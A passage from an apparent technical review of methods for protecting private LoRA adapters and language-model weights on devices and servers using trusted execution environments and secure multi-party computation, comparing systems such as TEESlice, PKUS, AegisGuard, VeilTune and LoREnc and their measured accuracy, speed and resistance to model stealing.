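| Surrogate, no protection | 92.55% | 85.05% | 66.79% |
| Surrogate, TEESlice | 50.92% | 68.64% | 46.93% |
| Surrogate, full shielding | 50.92% | 68.87% | 48.38% |
| Always guessing the commonest class | 50.92% | 68.38% | 52.71% |

On SST-2, both shielded scores equal the share of positive reviews, 444 out of 872, so the surrogate almost certainly gave every review the same label. On MRPC, the surrogates got only one or two more sentence pairs right, out of 408, than always guessing the same label would. On RTE, they did worse than always guessing the same label.

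The attack therefore learned almost nothing against either kind of protection, so its failure can't show that the two are equally strong. A competent attacker should have done better, at least on SST-2. That task has about 67,000 training examples, so the usual 1% limit would allow around 670 labeled reviews, which is normally plenty for a pretrained language model to beat a constant guess. With more queries, *StolenLoRA* copied adapters on vision transformers quite accurately using only their outputs.

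Li and colleagues report how well the attack worked on the BART hybrids but not how accurate the hybrids were at their tasks. Neither of their experiments used a large generative language model. The vision transformers, which they describe as large language models, classify images. BART can generate text, but here it only chose between two labels.

### Generative models with unmasked adapters

Cai, An and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on TEESlice, came closer in *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*. Their system, PKUS, lets a firm rent out its expertise through a cloud service without handing over the adapter that holds it. The adapters run in a TEE on the operator's server and the public backbone on an ordinary GPU.

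In tests on GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) and Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion), pruning removed 61–80% of the adapter weights. On sentiment, sentence comparison and question answering, the pruned models scored within 1 point of full fine-tuning or unpruned LoRA, whichever did better. This is good evidence that small adapters are accurate enough for narrow language tasks.

The Llama model took an average of 8.3 seconds per request across the three tasks, compared with 5.2 seconds on an unprotected GPU and 86.2 seconds entirely in the TEE. Communication was the main obstacle. An earlier version that sent a separate message for each adapter took 124.2 seconds, longer than the 83.8 seconds it took to run everything in the TEE. Grouping the messages and scheduling them better cut this to 10.4 seconds.

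However, PKUS appears to leak its adapters, because the design includes no masks. The GPU sends the TEE a list of features x and gets back B(Ax), so whoever controls the GPU sees both the input and the output of a linear calculation. An operator who sent a list with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere would get back the first column of BA. Repeating this for each position would reveal the adapter's whole effect on that layer. An operator who only watched the traffic could also work this out from about as many tokens as the layer has inputs, which is a few pages of text for a layer with 2,048 inputs.

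The TEE returns only these results and keeps the adapter's weights in its memory, as Cai and colleagues say, but the results are enough to reconstruct what the adapter does. The published speeds are therefore for a system without TEESlice's protection of the traffic.

LoRATEE (2025) masks its traffic. According to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026), it keeps private adapters and nonlinear operations in a TEE while a GPU runs the backbone's linear layers, the same division as in TEESlice. But LoRATEE's tests used SGX in simulation mode, which runs the software without the hardware's protection, so they don't show how fast the system would be with that protection.

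### Exposing some of the adapters

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AegisGuard*, also found that shielding every adapter causes too much communication. They therefore shield only the adapters that matter most for model stealing and run the others on the GPU. During training, AegisGuard adds random noise and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to rank the adapters by how much they would help someone steal the model. It then shrinks the shielded adapters, which reduces both their weights and the features they exchange with the GPU.

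AegisGuard was 2–3 times as fast as earlier divided systems and used a quarter as much secure memory. Attackers' surrogate models reached about 39% accuracy, the same as against a fully shielded model.

This approach gives up the guarantee that nothing on the GPU has learned from private data. The exposed adapters were trained on that data, and a thief can see what changed without subtracting the public network, because a LoRA adapter contains only the changes to the weights. The simulation argument therefore no longer applies, and the security rests on tests of particular attacks, as it does for partition after training. A better attack might find a use for the exposed adapters. The ranking also concerns model stealing, and an adapter of little use to a thief could still reveal whose letters were in the training data.

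TEESlice's pruning would delete an adapter that contributed little. AegisGuard is useful mainly when an adapter improves the model's accuracy but seems unlikely to help a thief, and in those cases the firm has to trust the ranking. For a product trained on medical letters, hiding all the adapters seems worth the extra time if the device has the capacity.

### Putting the backbone inside as well

Li, Ma and Yan avoid the traffic problem by running both the public backbone and the private adapter of their cloud service inside Intel TDX, on a processor without a GPU. Nothing needs to be masked, and attention works as usual. The service also protects the customer's text, which TEESlice isn't designed to do. The customer and the adapter's owner each check the TEE's credentials before sending it their secrets.

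The backbone was Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and the adapter extracted hotel and restaurant requirements from conversations. The protected service got 60.00% of 400 cases completely right, compared with 62.00% for the same adapter on a GPU, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the adapter, the backbone got 14.25% right, even with three worked examples in each prompt. Most of the accuracy on this task therefore came from the small private part, which is the case TEESlice is designed for.

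The complete service had a reported overhead of 0.94% compared with running the same model directly inside the same TEE. This figure covers the extra networking and security software, but not the overhead of TDX itself or of running without a GPU. The outputs matched in all 400 cases, as they should when both versions do the same arithmetic.

The experiments also show that a public backbone still needs protection against tampering. Li, Ma and Yan swapped the backbone's file after the software had checked it but before the model loaded. All 180 outputs changed with ordinary loading, but none changed when the software loaded the in-memory copy it had already checked. TEESlice needs similar protection, because its test of the GPU's answers works only if the TEE prepared that test from the right backbone.

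For a short referral letter, running a model of this size in a modern TEE may be enough for the camera firm. Splitting the model becomes attractive again when the backbone is too large or the TEE is too slow.

### When the letters belong to someone else

TEESlice assumes that the firm owns both the adapter and the training data. But a hospital might refuse to share its letters, while the firm refuses to show the hospital an adapter it has already trained on other data. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with secure multi-party computation instead of a TEE.

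The two sides split every secret number into two random-looking shares and give one to each computer. For example, 7 might become 52 and −45. Each computer can add numbers, or multiply them by public weights, using only its own shares. To multiply two secret numbers, the computers must exchange messages. A public backbone therefore helps here too. The hospital also needs no encryption to run the early blocks that have no adapters.

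Xie and colleagues first showed why the adapter needs such thorough protection. Several earlier methods hide the hospital's data but let the hospital see intermediate results of the training. An attacker in the hospital's position used the internal features for one batch of 32 examples to build a copy that agreed with the real adapter on 99.2% of test inputs. A copy built from only the scores for each class agreed on about 94%. This also supports the concern about PKUS, which returns each adapter's output directly.

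VeilTune hides everything that depends on the adapter until training ends, then gives the finished adapter only to the firm. With the language model RoBERTa-large, it came within 0.3 to 1.7 points of ordinary training on four tasks with few training examples. On SST-2, it was 3.5 times as fast as the best earlier method and 26 times as fast as fine-tuning the whole model in the same way.

These guarantees assume that both sides follow the procedure, though either may try to learn what it can from what it sees. A third party also has to supply random numbers in advance without colluding with either side. The firm still needs a TEE to ship the adapter on a device.

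### When the backbone is the secret

Every design that starts from a public backbone hides only what the firm added. That suits the camera firm, whose private knowledge is about moles and referral letters. It doesn't help a developer that has spent heavily on pretraining its own language model and wants to run it on customers' devices, because that developer's main asset is the backbone. *CoreGuard* (2024) similarly objects that shielding only the adapters mainly suits traditional single-task models.

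The limit also affects firms that have no backbone of their own. An adapter can specialize a public model, but it can't easily supply general abilities that the model lacks. If the best closed models are much better at a firm's task than anything it can download, the firm gives up that extra performance in exchange for protection.

A developer with a secret backbone has to choose between full shielding and some form of partition after training. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, propose a version of the second option that needs no retraining. Any table of weights is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. LoREnc removes the few largest patterns, L, from each layer and ships only the remainder, W − L. It then adds L to the adapter, so that the two parts together give the right result:

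(W − L) + (L + BA) = W + BA

LoREnc also splits the enlarged adapter into two parts, one kept in ordinary storage and the other used as a key that secure hardware protects.

With four patterns removed from each layer, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced meaningless pictures without the key and normal ones with it. Llama 3 also became useless without its key. The method increased the arithmetic by 0.40%, and part of the image generator ran 0.22% more slowly when tested on a phone.

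Retraining recovers more of the damaged model's performance than Ahn and colleagues suggest. They measured how well generated pictures matched their captions. The original model scored 0.267 and the damaged model scored 0.118. Retraining the damaged model on 100,000 examples raised its score to 0.231, closing about three-quarters of the gap after a single pass through the data, though Ahn and colleagues describe the result as far below the original. A thief with that much data could also start from another public image generator, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would work better than retraining the damaged model.

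The key is a more serious problem when the attacker owns the device. Ahn and colleagues describe authorized users fetching it from secure hardware and combining it with the other weights as the model runs. If that happens in ordinary memory, a paying customer could copy all the parts and add them up to get the complete fine-tuned model. Keeping the key's calculations inside the TEE would prevent direct copying, but the results would need masking before they returned to the GPU, and the published overhead doesn't include that step. Ahn and colleagues exclude leaked keys from their threat model and claim only practical resistance to the attacks they consider, not a formal guarantee.
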